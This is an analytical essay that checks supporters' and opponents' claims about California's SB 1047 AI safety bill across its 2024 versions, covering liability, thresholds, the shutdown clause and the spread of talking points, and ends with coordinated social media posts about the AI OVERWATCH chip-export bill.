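Critics in the spring had a better case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the March version, in which the developer's own safety finding had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that Wiener later changed this to "provide reasonable assurance". Excluding a possibility sounds much closer to proof than providing assurance does, and the bill did not define either phrase before June 5.

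In April, the claim that a developer had to prove its model safe to escape the other duties would therefore have been a contested reading, but it would have been false to say that every developer had to do so, because one that could not meet the test could still train under safeguards. Midha cannot rely on the old wording either, because it was no longer in the bill and "reasonably" had always set a weaker standard than "can't possibly".

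Researchers at Caltech who opposed SB 1047 called the level of confidence it supposedly demanded "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that it is very hard to discover everything a large language model can do, and that developers are still working out how to test for it. But when the researchers released their letter, the bill required only reasonable assurance, which it expressly defined as less than certainty. So although they were right about AI models, their objection is another misrepresentation of the bill.

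A more serious version of the objection came from a committee that supported the bill. Under the June 20 text, a developer's protocol had to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about both the original model and altered copies, including copies that other people had fine-tuned below the limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the model up to that limit, and said it was "not clear that this is possible." The committee cited leaked specifications that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone could begin to change the model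 with about one 65-millionth as much text as was used to train it.

The committee's solution was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the limit from 2027, which would not have helped a developer releasing a model before then. The committee was sympathetic to the bill and still used the word "guaranteeing", so it is hard to criticize opponents harshly for using it too, although its literal meaning contradicts the definition of reasonable assurance. But a critic who said that no available test could provide even reasonable assurance about altered copies was making a prediction, and the committee's own figures supported it.

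In August, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, which shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct. The June wording required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer "will not produce" a model posing an unreasonable risk. Under the final wording, the protocol had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing such a model, a standard a company could meet and still produce something dangerous.

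Brookings thought the change would probably make developers somewhat less rigorous and the law more predictable, because courts can draw on centuries of decisions about reasonable care.

The final text still banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", and the ban did not mention how careful the developer had been. A court might have decided that a risk was unreasonable only if a careful developer would have refused to take it, or that the ban applied regardless of care. Opponents could therefore argue that reasonable care would not always be enough, which is a contested reading of the final text but a better argument than the claim about guarantees.

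### When the Attorney General could sue

Wiener's July 1 letter also contained an error. To reassure startups, he wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only if a developer had failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

The June 5 text did not say this, and neither did the final one. They attached the condition of harm to different remedies:

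Remedy | June 5 text | Final text
---|---|---
Civil penalty against a developer | Any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation, from 2026, caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety
Injunction | Only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or with an imminent threat to public safety | Any violation
Damages | No separate condition of harm, but only for violations from July 2025 | No separate condition of harm

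Under the June 5 text, a developer that had never written a safety protocol could have faced a penalty in 2026 even if its model had hurt nobody. Where the text did require harm, the harm could have been far less than a catastrophe, such as a single theft.

The version in print on July 1 was dated June 20. At the June 18 hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee's analysis records that he had also agreed to restructure the enforcement rules later. The analysis describes the Attorney General's powers much as the June 5 text does. It says injunctions, damages and shutdown orders were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat, which is broader than the clause itself, but it lists the civil penalty separately, without that condition.

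Wiener probably did not limit penalties to cases of harm in either the June 20 or the July 3 version. The August amendments narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm, which would have been unnecessary if an earlier version had already done so. Brookings wrote that, before the last amendment, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices that had not yet hurt anyone. a16z also mentioned no requirement of harm when it described the July 3 penalties in August, but it opposed the bill and had little reason to point one out.

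On this evidence, Wiener's statement was a misrepresentation, and the later amendments did not make it true. Brookings was right that a limit was added after he wrote. But it described the trigger for a penalty as "critical harm", when much smaller harms would have met the condition.

The error affected a wider argument about liability. Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, and that the liability SB 1047 created was "profoundly smaller". a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. Such contracts may limit claims by a developer's customers, but most victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

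The firm had a stronger case when it said that the bill created new civil liability. Tort law compensates people who have been harmed, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state go to court over a missing protocol or an untested model. Wiener was right that many more people can sue under tort law. His view that the bill added only a little liability is a value judgement, but he supported it with a false account of when the Attorney General could act. The firm exaggerated when it wrote that the bill let the Attorney General "impose massive penalties", because the Attorney General could only have asked a court to impose them.

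### An honest mistake under both versions

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and releases it in March 2026. The company tests whether the model could help someone attack a power grid and finds little danger. Its chief technology officer signs a statement that the risk is low, and believes it. But the testers never fine-tuned the model on hacking material before testing it, a check that two rival companies routinely run. In June, an employee tells the Attorney General about the missing check. In September, criminals fine-tune a copy of the model and use it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid.

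The officer would not have committed perjury under the July version, because the officer did not know the sworn statement was wrong. If the officer had seen a failed test and sworn that the model had passed, the maximum sentence would have been four years. The final version required no oath, so even that lie would have led to civil liability rather than a perjury charge.

The company is in a worse position because it can break the rules even if it is honest. Both versions required a protocol that explained in detail how the company would test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. In June, three months before the attack, the Attorney General could argue that the protocol didn't meet this requirement. Under the July version, if its penalties worked as they had on June 5, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $20 million, at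 that point. Under the final version, the state would have had to show an imminent threat to public safety to get a penalty that early, but it could have asked a court to order the missing test.

After the attack, the company would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million under either version if a court found that it had broken the rules, and possibly damages many times larger. Under the July version, the court would have asked whether the protocol had provided reasonable assurance. That would have been hard to argue, because the protocol left out an obvious way of making the model dangerous. Under the final version, the court would have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. Following its own protocol would have helped the company's case, but its rivals' better protocols would have weakened it.

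If no other developer had thought of the test either, the company would have had a good defence under the reasonable care standard. Its defence would have been weaker under reasonable assurance, because a protocol can match everyone else's and still give little reason for confidence. Even under the final version, the Attorney General could have relied instead on the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the court would have had to decide whether the company's care was a defence to that claim.

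## Claims about startups, open-source models and companies leaving California

Only the developer of a covered model could have faced penalties under SB 1047's model safety rules, so much of the dispute was about who counted as a developer. That depended on thresholds that Wiener changed three times in 2024.

Version | Training a model from scratch | Fine-tuning someone else's covered model
---|---|---
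February 7 to May 16 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to a 2024 model trained with that much | No amount of fine-tuning produced a new model
June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing more than $100 million | Above 25 percent of the original computing power, the result stopped counting as a derivative
June 20 and July 3 | As on June 5 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, at any cost
August | As on June 5 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, costing more than $10 million

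### Whether the bill applied to startups

Dean Ball noted in February that the original wording could have covered a small company, because the performance test had no minimum cost. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing this test with the $100 million minimum "severely weakens" the bill. Critics were right to say before June 5 that SB 1047 could apply to startups, but later claims that it applied to cheap, capable models were based on an earlier version.

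On July 1, Wiener told the investors that startups were not covered at all. But the bill's July 3 text had no exemption for startups, as a16z pointed out. It set thresholds for models and did not mention a company's size or age.

The firm also said that early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, so a company that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, data and three models would have stayed well below it. The firm's evidence showed that some startups could afford to train a model above the threshold, but not that they routinely did so.

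Wiener's statement is a contested reading that depends on whether a company able to spend $100 million on one model is still a startup. He also wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", a contested reading that the Assembly committee had also offered in June. Elsewhere in his letter he described the rule more fully, adding that using "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning could also create obligations.

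a16z predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many more companies. It noted that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and it cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s on supercomputers, which would now apply to a smartphone.

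The comparison fails for models trained from scratch because, as Timothy B. Lee pointed out, the $100 million minimum would have excluded increasingly powerful models as computing power got cheaper. The argument was better for fine-tuning, because the July text set no minimum cost for it. If prices halved every two years, the cost of fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen from about $30 million to $10 million in a little over three years.

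The firm also misrepresented the bill by objecting that the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds from 2027 with "no requirements or guardrails". The June amendments, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed them, required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, cover the models that posed the greatest risk, and take advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. The Division also could not change the $100 million minimum. It could, however, have lowered the fine-tuning limit, and until August the bill had no minimum cost to protect small companies from that change.

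### Derivatives and the definition of "developer"

a16z's broadest claim was that "covered model derivatives" had no threshold of any kind, so that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The first half is correct. A copy of a covered model counted as a derivative even if someone had changed it only slightly, or not at all.

The second half does not follow, because the bill placed its duties on developers, not on everyone who owned a derivative. The July text defined a developer as someone who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one with enough computing power. Its list of unlawful acts named developers and the operators of large computing clusters. A startup that made a derivative was neither, although it would have had to follow the whistleblower rules if it worked as a developer's contractor.

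The claim that anyone who modified a model would be subject to the law is therefore a misrepresentation. It would also have been false in the spring, when the definition of "developer" excluded "an application developer using sourced models". The Assembly committee removed the definition's list of exclusions in June because it might have let large companies avoid the law. For example, a company that bought its own computing cluster might have argued that it was a cluster and not a developer.

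Brookings responded to the firm by citing the definition of "developer". It directed this response at the firm's accurate statement about the cost of fine-tuning, but the response does refute the claim about derivatives. MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI "Developers"* interpreted the definition the same way. It contrasted California's computing threshold with a Colorado law that mainly uses a model's output to determine whether someone who modifies the model becomes a developer.

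Fei-Fei Li made a similar claim when she wrote that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every possible use of their model. This misrepresented the bill, because the July text did not require that of coders who built on someone else's model, or even of the largest developers.

### A startup that spends $2 million

Suppose a startup downloads a covered open-source model and spends $2 million fine-tuning it to answer tax questions. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the fine-tuning limit.

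Under the July text, the startup's version would have counted as a derivative, so the startup would not have been a developer. It would not have had to give the state a safety protocol, sworn certificate or audit. The company that trained the original model would still have been responsible for taking reasonable measures against critical harm from the startup's version.

The startup's position would have changed if computing power had become 15 times cheaper, which would take about eight years if prices halved every two years. Its $2 million would then have bought 3 × 10^25 FLOP, making the startup the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties of a large laboratory. If it then broke a rule, the state could have sought a penalty even if nobody had been harmed. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model."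 That would have been $200,000 if a court counted only the fine-tuning, but more than $10 million if it also counted the original training at the prices of the time. The bill did not specify whether to include the original training.

The August amendments removed this danger. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not count as a developer, and that no agency could change that threshold. Only a company's own fine-tuning counted, so a startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a model would have stayed under the threshold even if someone else had already spent $9 million fine-tuning it.

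The same amendments created a drafting problem for the original developer. The California Legislature's final text also put the $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The startup's model did not meet the cost condition, so it was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, repeated the odd wording in its September summary of the bill.

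Wiener almost certainly did not intend to leave out the cheapest modifications, which are also the most common. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might also have counted the startup's version as a derivative because the term included a copy "combined with other software", and the startup would probably have built its model into a tax program. But a lawyer for the original developer could have argued that the company had no duties over the startup's version. After August, the clearest point in this example was that the startup itself had no duties.

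The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which addressed the spring version of the bill, pointed out that small companies often build on open-source models that larger ones release. People had already uploaded more than 600 modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If the bill discouraged companies like Meta from releasing such models, startups would lose access to them, even those that weren't developers themselves. Whether this prediction was sound depends on what the bill required of open-source developers.

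### The shutdown clause, word by word

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. A developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have made it impossible to release an open-source covered model lawfully. Whether the bill imposed that duty depended on a few words, which Wiener changed several times.

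Until June 5, the bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". "Person" included any individual or company, so the definition seemed to cover even a stranger's laptop. The California Legislature's June 5 print of the bill shows both this wording and its replacement.

The AI Alliance read the clause this way and asked Wiener to limit developers' duties to models under their control. This reading was contested, but arguably the most natural one. Brookings was wrong to write that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control. Wiener wrote that he believed the bill had "never required" developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. His claim also depends on a contested reading, in which "a person" means the developer.

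The June 5 amendment limited the clause to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the owner neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. Ordinary open-source licences fit that description because they offer everyone the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the Assembly committee removed it two weeks later.

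The committee replaced the definition of a full shutdown with a much shorter one. From June 20, the term meant stopping "any of the following": training a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

The words "controlled by a developer" clearly protected a company whose model other people had modified. They also protected it for exact copies, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. But the second item, "a covered model", had no such limit, and a16z argued that it applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". Courts often assume that legislators intend a difference in wording to matter, and this condition appeared in one item but not in the one before it.

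Wiener had the better argument. Every copy a stranger downloads is an unmodified copy, and so a derivative. If "a covered model" included those copies, the limit in the third item would have had no effect on them, and courts usually avoid a reading that makes part of a law pointless. Other clauses in the July text, including the one on cybersecurity, also paired "the covered model" with derivatives "controlled by the developer", which suggests that the drafters thought of the covered model as the copy the developer kept.

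The Assembly committee's analysis also supports him. It stated that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". Developers could build the capability into the hardware running a model rather than the model itself, it added, so the open-source models people downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch. a16z's own letter acknowledged that courts consult legislative history when a law is ambiguous.

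Even so, the clause was badly drafted. The phrase "any of the following" created a loophole for developers, who might have claimed that being able to stop only the training was enough. Like the bill, a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory listed "a covered model" without any condition about control. Under the June 20 and July 3 texts, a16z's description and Wiener's were both contested readings. Wiener's was more convincing, but he was wrong to call the amended clause "crystal clear".

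The August amendments changed "any" to "all" and added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". From then on, the claim that developers had to be able to shut down other people's copies was a misrepresentation.

These dates and words explain why outside writers disagreed. Hashim and Lovely called the claim false after the August amendments had begun, relying on Wiener's statement about derivatives. That statement did not answer a16z's objection, which was about the item next to derivatives. Brookings compared the two items and called Li's claim ambiguous because she made it before Wiener closed the gap. Hashim and Lovely were right about anyone who repeated the claim after the August text appeared, but too harsh on those who made it in July. Li's prediction that the clause would "devastate" the open-source community relied on a contested reading.

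### A ban or a deterrent

Y Combinator claimed that the shutdown and testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener listed the claim that the bill would "effectively ban open source releases" among the investors' false statements.

No version of SB 1047 prohibited open-source release as such. The July and final texts prohibited releasing any covered model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A critic who wrote that the bill banned open-source AI was misrepresenting it. Y Combinator's wording, "could function as," was more careful because it was a prediction about the bill's effect.

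The prediction was plausible for the largest models because of a duty that attracted less attention than the kill switch. Before release, a developer had to put safeguards in place to prevent critical harm from the covered model "and covered model derivatives". Neither the July text nor the final one limited this duty to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A company could therefore have had no duty to shut down a stranger's copy but still have had to take precautions against what the stranger might do with it.

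Those precautions are hard to take with an open-source model. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open-source models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepted that a jury might therefore find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous model without restrictions. A company that kept its model on its own servers could have met the same legal standard more easily, because it could monitor users and block suspicious requests. Developers also had to take steps to ensure that harmful actions by derivatives of their models could be traced, which is difficult when anyone can run a copy in private.

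The August text reduced this deterrent by changing the standard to reasonable care and excluding harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if terrorists modified an open-source model but could just as easily have built an equally dangerous one without it. A developer would still have had to worry about harms that would have been harder to cause without its model, which were the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

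Brookings thought the bill would matter for open-source release only where existing negligence law did not already impose a similar standard. This is fair about the standard of care, but a company considering a release would also have had to consider the cost of audits and the chance of a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Under every version of SB 1047, it was reasonable to predict that the bill would discourage companies from releasing their most powerful models openly. Wiener's reply that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was a less convincing prediction.

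Wiener pointed to the protections he had added for open source. a16z answered that the bill contained none. That was an exaggeration, because the bill limited the requirement to shut down derivatives, and this limit mattered mainly to open-source developers. The firm was right that the other provisions offered little. A member of the open-source community would have had one of five seats on the Board of Frontier Models. Wiener described a new advisory committee as a body to "advocate for" open-source AI. Under the July text, it would write testing guidelines for open-source models that could not cause critical harm, advise on possible tax credits for models outside the bill, and advise the Division on future policy. Neither the seat nor the committee would have relieved a company releasing a covered model of any duty.

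### Whether a developer could escape by moving

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", and that this gave innovators a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". On August 2, a16z objected that the bill contained no such rule.

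The firm was right about the wording. The July text defined a developer as a "person" who trained a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other private organisation. Neither definition mentioned California. The only geographical limit in the main definitions applied to critical infrastructure, whose loss had to affect security, the economy, health or safety "in the state". This limited one kind of harm, not the companies responsible for it. Wiener's comparison with privacy law weakens his argument, because the California Consumer Privacy Act expressly covers businesses that do business in California. The August amendments did not add similar words to SB 1047.

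Read literally, the bill applied to developers in Texas or France just as it did to those in San Francisco, because its lack of wording about California did not exempt developers elsewhere. Y Combinator's statement that developers outside California were free of the burden "as written" therefore misrepresented the bill.

a16z had a more sophisticated argument. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so they would have had to supply the limit that the bill lacked. The firm cited a ruling that California's labour law did not protect a non-resident for work done in another state, even though she sometimes worked in California. By the same reasoning, a court might have refused to apply the rules on training to a model trained entirely in Texas.

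The rules on release would have been harder to avoid. A Texas company would have been acting in California at least when it made its model available there. a16z cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) on interstate commerce, but in that case the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The ruling shows that California can set conditions for goods sold there even when companies make them elsewhere, though it did not settle how courts would treat an AI law.

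Wiener's argument would have been weakest for a laboratory that moved to Texas, trained a covered model there and used it only within the company. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the ban on risky models in the July version of the bill covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use, and it found the effect on in-house models unclear. Such a company might have escaped most of the bill, but probably not if it wanted Californian customers.

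Wiener's description of the bill's reach is a contested reading, narrower than the literal text and close to the limit a court might have set. a16z was correct that the bill did not require developers to do business in California. Its conclusion that they could avoid the bill "by moving out of state" was also a contested reading, and a doubtful one for any company that kept selling in California. The firm weakened its own case by arguing in the same letter that the bill placed a tremendous burden on interstate commerce, since that burden would have been much smaller if companies could escape the bill simply by moving.

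The claim that companies would leave California was a prediction. Wiener wrote in July that people had forecast the same exodus over the state's privacy and climate laws, and that San Francisco had "quickly" recovered from its last supposed decline. a16z replied in August that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Neither argument separates the effect of a safety law from other reasons companies move, such as cheaper land, lower taxes and easier hiring.

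The firm's most relevant examples were Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Neither company had to move to do this. The EU's rules applied to anyone selling there, and Wiener said his bill would work the same way in California. To avoid SB 1047, a developer would have had to give up its customers in California, even if it moved its offices out of the state.

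## How claims spread through letters, the press and paid posts

Critics of SB 1047 made many of the same claims in the summer of 2024. Some had read the bill, and others were repeating what they had heard. If several people read a clause separately and all misunderstand it, the clause is probably unclear. A hundred copies of one letter are weaker evidence of that, because they reflect only one reading. Copying often leaves traces, such as a phrase that appears in several documents but not in the bill, or a mistake that several writers share.

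### From spring posts to a letter from 140 founders

Dean Ball had warned about felony charges in February, and in the spring other critics cited an official document that seemed to support him. From the New World quoted the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that counties would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars in "increased incarceration costs" because the bill expanded felony perjury. The estimate covered only the cost of punishing lies, because perjury does not include honest mistakes.

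The same post described a hypothetical case in which an AI model writes a harmless introductory email and someone sends it with a link to malware. Chamber of Progress later based its argument about perjury on almost the same example, but phishing is common enough that the two writers may have thought of it separately.

On June 19, a16z published its careful version of the prison claim, which was about "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency. By June 23, two looser versions were also circulating, and Geek News Central's blog post *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reprinted parts of both. One was in a letter posted by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in which a coalition objected that developers could face criminal liability "for actions beyond their control". The other was the sentence about jail in Y Combinator's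 letter.

The two letters share a false idea but very little wording, so their writers probably picked up the same misreading without working from a shared draft. The coalition also attacked the limited duty exemption, which had been removed from the bill three days before the blog post appeared.

More than 140 AI startup founders signed Y Combinator's letter. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* described their companies as working in fields from healthcare to finance. Few such companies would have trained a model covered by the bill. By signing, the founders endorsed Y Combinator's text, which they could do without having read the bill.

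Some of the letter's wording suggests that its drafters weren't working closely from the bill either. Y Combinator warned that a "frontier model" designation could apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill did not use that term to decide which models it covered, and that its thresholds would exclude ordinary software.

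a16z, meanwhile, had launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quoted the site's claim that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". On July 15, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, used nearly the same words in a summary of what opponents believed, without quotation marks and without mentioning the site. The claim is a prediction, so nobody could have checked it against the bill, but the wording had moved from a campaign website into a reporter's own prose within weeks.

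The clearest sign of copying is in an August letter from the trade association for venture capital firms. NVCA (2024) warned of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities", the phrase a16z had used in June. It also quoted a penalty of 10 percent of the cost, "excluding labor cost", of developing a model, but the July text based the penalty on the cost of the computing power used in training. The association had apparently copied from an old version of the bill or from another opponent's summary of one.

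### From Fortune to Congress

Fei-Fei Li's article against the bill appeared in Fortune in early August. She had already taken a side by July, when Goldman listed her among the bill's critics. Fortune did not mention that a16z had a stake in her startup, which readers needed to know to judge how independent her opinion was. But the stake doesn't show that she got her arguments from the firm.

Li's complaint that coders would have to predict every use of their models resembles the Y Combinator letter's statement that developers "cannot predict all possible applications of their models". Many AI researchers would say the same, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

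Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on August 7, and Representative Ro Khanna issued a statement on August 13. On August 15, they and six other California House Democrats asked Governor Newsom in a letter to veto the bill. They argued that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024) and that the bill was "skewed toward" extreme and hypothetical dangers. On the same day, an Assembly committee approved the bill and Wiener announced his August amendments, so the members were criticizing a text that was about to change.

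Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then issued her own statement. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply on behalf of Encode Justice, Gandhi wrote that Pelosi had repeated many of the letter's points and that the members were echoing industry "talking points", whether they meant to or not.

The evidence for that accusation is mixed. Lofgren herself had made the members' central argument, that safety testing is immature, a week earlier, and it was not among the seven main objections in a16z's August 2 letter to Wiener. The members' warning about companies leaving resembles Y Combinator's but is more accurate, because they added that companies might "simply not release models in California".

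Trade groups then began citing the House members. The first footnote in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) links to the House letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren and Khanna. On August 28, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) listed Pelosi, the congressional delegation, business groups and AI leaders as signs of growing opposition. If Gandhi was right about where the members got their arguments, the industry was citing its own arguments as if they came from others. R Street, which had circulated the June coalition letter, also signed the August one.

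Even so, some opponents were still reading the bill. In its letter, NetChoice discussed the Government Operations Agency's power to revise definitions under "the amended text", so it was working from the August version. But it overstated this power, since the agency could not change the dollar thresholds.

Other objections look independent because nobody else was making them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that he shared the bill's aim of making developers more accountable but worried that it overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers. A campaign is unlikely to have distributed that argument. The AI Alliance's spring objection to the shutdown clause also looks independent, because it was based on the bill's wording.

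OpenAI joined the opposition on August 21 with a letter to Wiener. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Because these were a value judgement and a prediction, the letter gave the campaign a famous supporter without adding a new interpretation of the bill's text.

### The claim about federal guidance

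According to Gandhi, the House members also wrote that the bill would make developers follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Gandhi called both claims wrong, because the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance and NIST had published some in July.

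The final text supports Gandhi on the requirement. It would have required developers to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other bodies, so a company could have read the guidance and done something else. The members' claim misrepresents that text.

However, the members wrote four days before the August text was published, and Gandhi replied by citing terms from that text, including "reasonable care" and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. In its June letter, the coalition had complained about the cost of "implementing safety guidance from multiple sources", so the members may have repeated an objection to older wording. Whether they also misdescribed the July 3 version depends on how much weight a court would have given federal guidance when judging a developer's safeguards.

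The members were partly right about whether the guidance existed. NIST's July publications included detailed recommendations on managing the risks of large models, but its guidance on preventing misuse was still a draft open for public comment. NIST also had a general framework for managing AI risks, which Lofgren and Anna Eshoo praised in a follow-up letter to the Speaker of the Assembly that House Science Committee Democrats published. By September, other opponents treated the July material as real. CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) offered support for a different bill that built on the standards NIST had "just released".

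The members could have made the stronger argument that the science of testing was too undeveloped for a law to rely on. Roll Call reported roughly this argument, writing that the bill's technical solutions depended on standards still in development.

### What reporters checked

News reports differed in how much of the bill they showed readers. ITPro summarized Y Combinator's letter point by point and quoted neither the bill nor Wiener. It left out the letter's sentence about jail, but reported that "the letter noted" that companies outside California would not face the bill's thresholds. The word "noted" implies that the claim is true, so ITPro endorsed a misrepresentation.

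Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* did print the sentence about jail, taking the letter from Politico's coverage.

Goldman did much more reporting. The article quoted short phrases from the bill, including "under penalty of perjury", and fairly quoted interviews with people on both sides. But it also reprinted a false statement by Wiener, the bill's author, about when the Attorney General could sue.

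Transformer, whose editor favoured the bill, quoted Wiener's denial of the jail claim and the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. Its quotation of the ban included the phrase "a hazardous capability will be exercised", although by July the bill referred to critical harm instead. The outdated wording mattered little here because the ban worked in much the same way under both versions, but Transformer had made the same kind of mistake as the venture capitalists.

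Neither Goldman nor Transformer explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie. One sentence on this would have let readers judge the jail claim themselves instead of having to choose whether to believe Y Combinator or Wiener.

Some coverage of the House members' letter was also second-hand. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* opened by naming four of the eight signatories. PYMNTS credited Industry Insider and named the same four in the same order. The repetition was harmless, but an error in the first article could have spread the same way.

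### Near-identical posts about the AI OVERWATCH Act

In 2026, investigators exposed campaigns whose backers were harder to identify than the signatories of a letter. Much of the evidence comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and often criticizes OpenAI. Model Republic generally separates what it found from what it suspects, but writers who later describe its reports often do not.

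One campaign opposed a bill on chip exports. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025. The bill would require a licence for each sale of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block a sale before officials could approve it.

The bill attracted little attention until January 15, the day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Over the next 27 hours, about a dozen conservative accounts on X, several with more than a million followers, attacked it in similar terms. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* counted seven that accused the bill of stripping Trump of power and three that named Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their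 Deep State partners". Two also wrote "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, an error people rarely make unless they are pasting text.

Several of the claims contradict the text that Mast introduced, which U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) sets out:

Claim in the posts | Text of December 18, 2025 | Outcome
---|---|---
Democrats sponsored the bill | Mast and six other Republicans introduced it | Misrepresentation
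Jeffries could "greenlight" sales to China | Congress could block a licence but could not grant one | Misrepresentation
Jeffries would have a veto over Trump's China policy | Blocking a sale would take a joint resolution, which needs both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Misrepresentation
The bill strips Trump of control over chip exports | Officials would have to cancel existing licences, refuse new ones until they had sent Congress a strategy, and then give 30 days' notice of each approval | Contested reading

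Model Republic treated the claim about Trump's power as a matter of interpretation, and compared the bill to a 1976 law under which Congress reviews arms sales. The comparison is fair for the notice period, but it leaves out the temporary ban, which would have taken away the president's power to sell chips to China while it lasted. The posts were wrong about who would gain control, but they had some basis for saying that Trump would lose some.

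David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared one of the posts with the single word "Correct". The post claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Model Republic acknowledged that Sacks may have meant to endorse only the post's argument about presidential power, but he gave an official's approval to the whole post.

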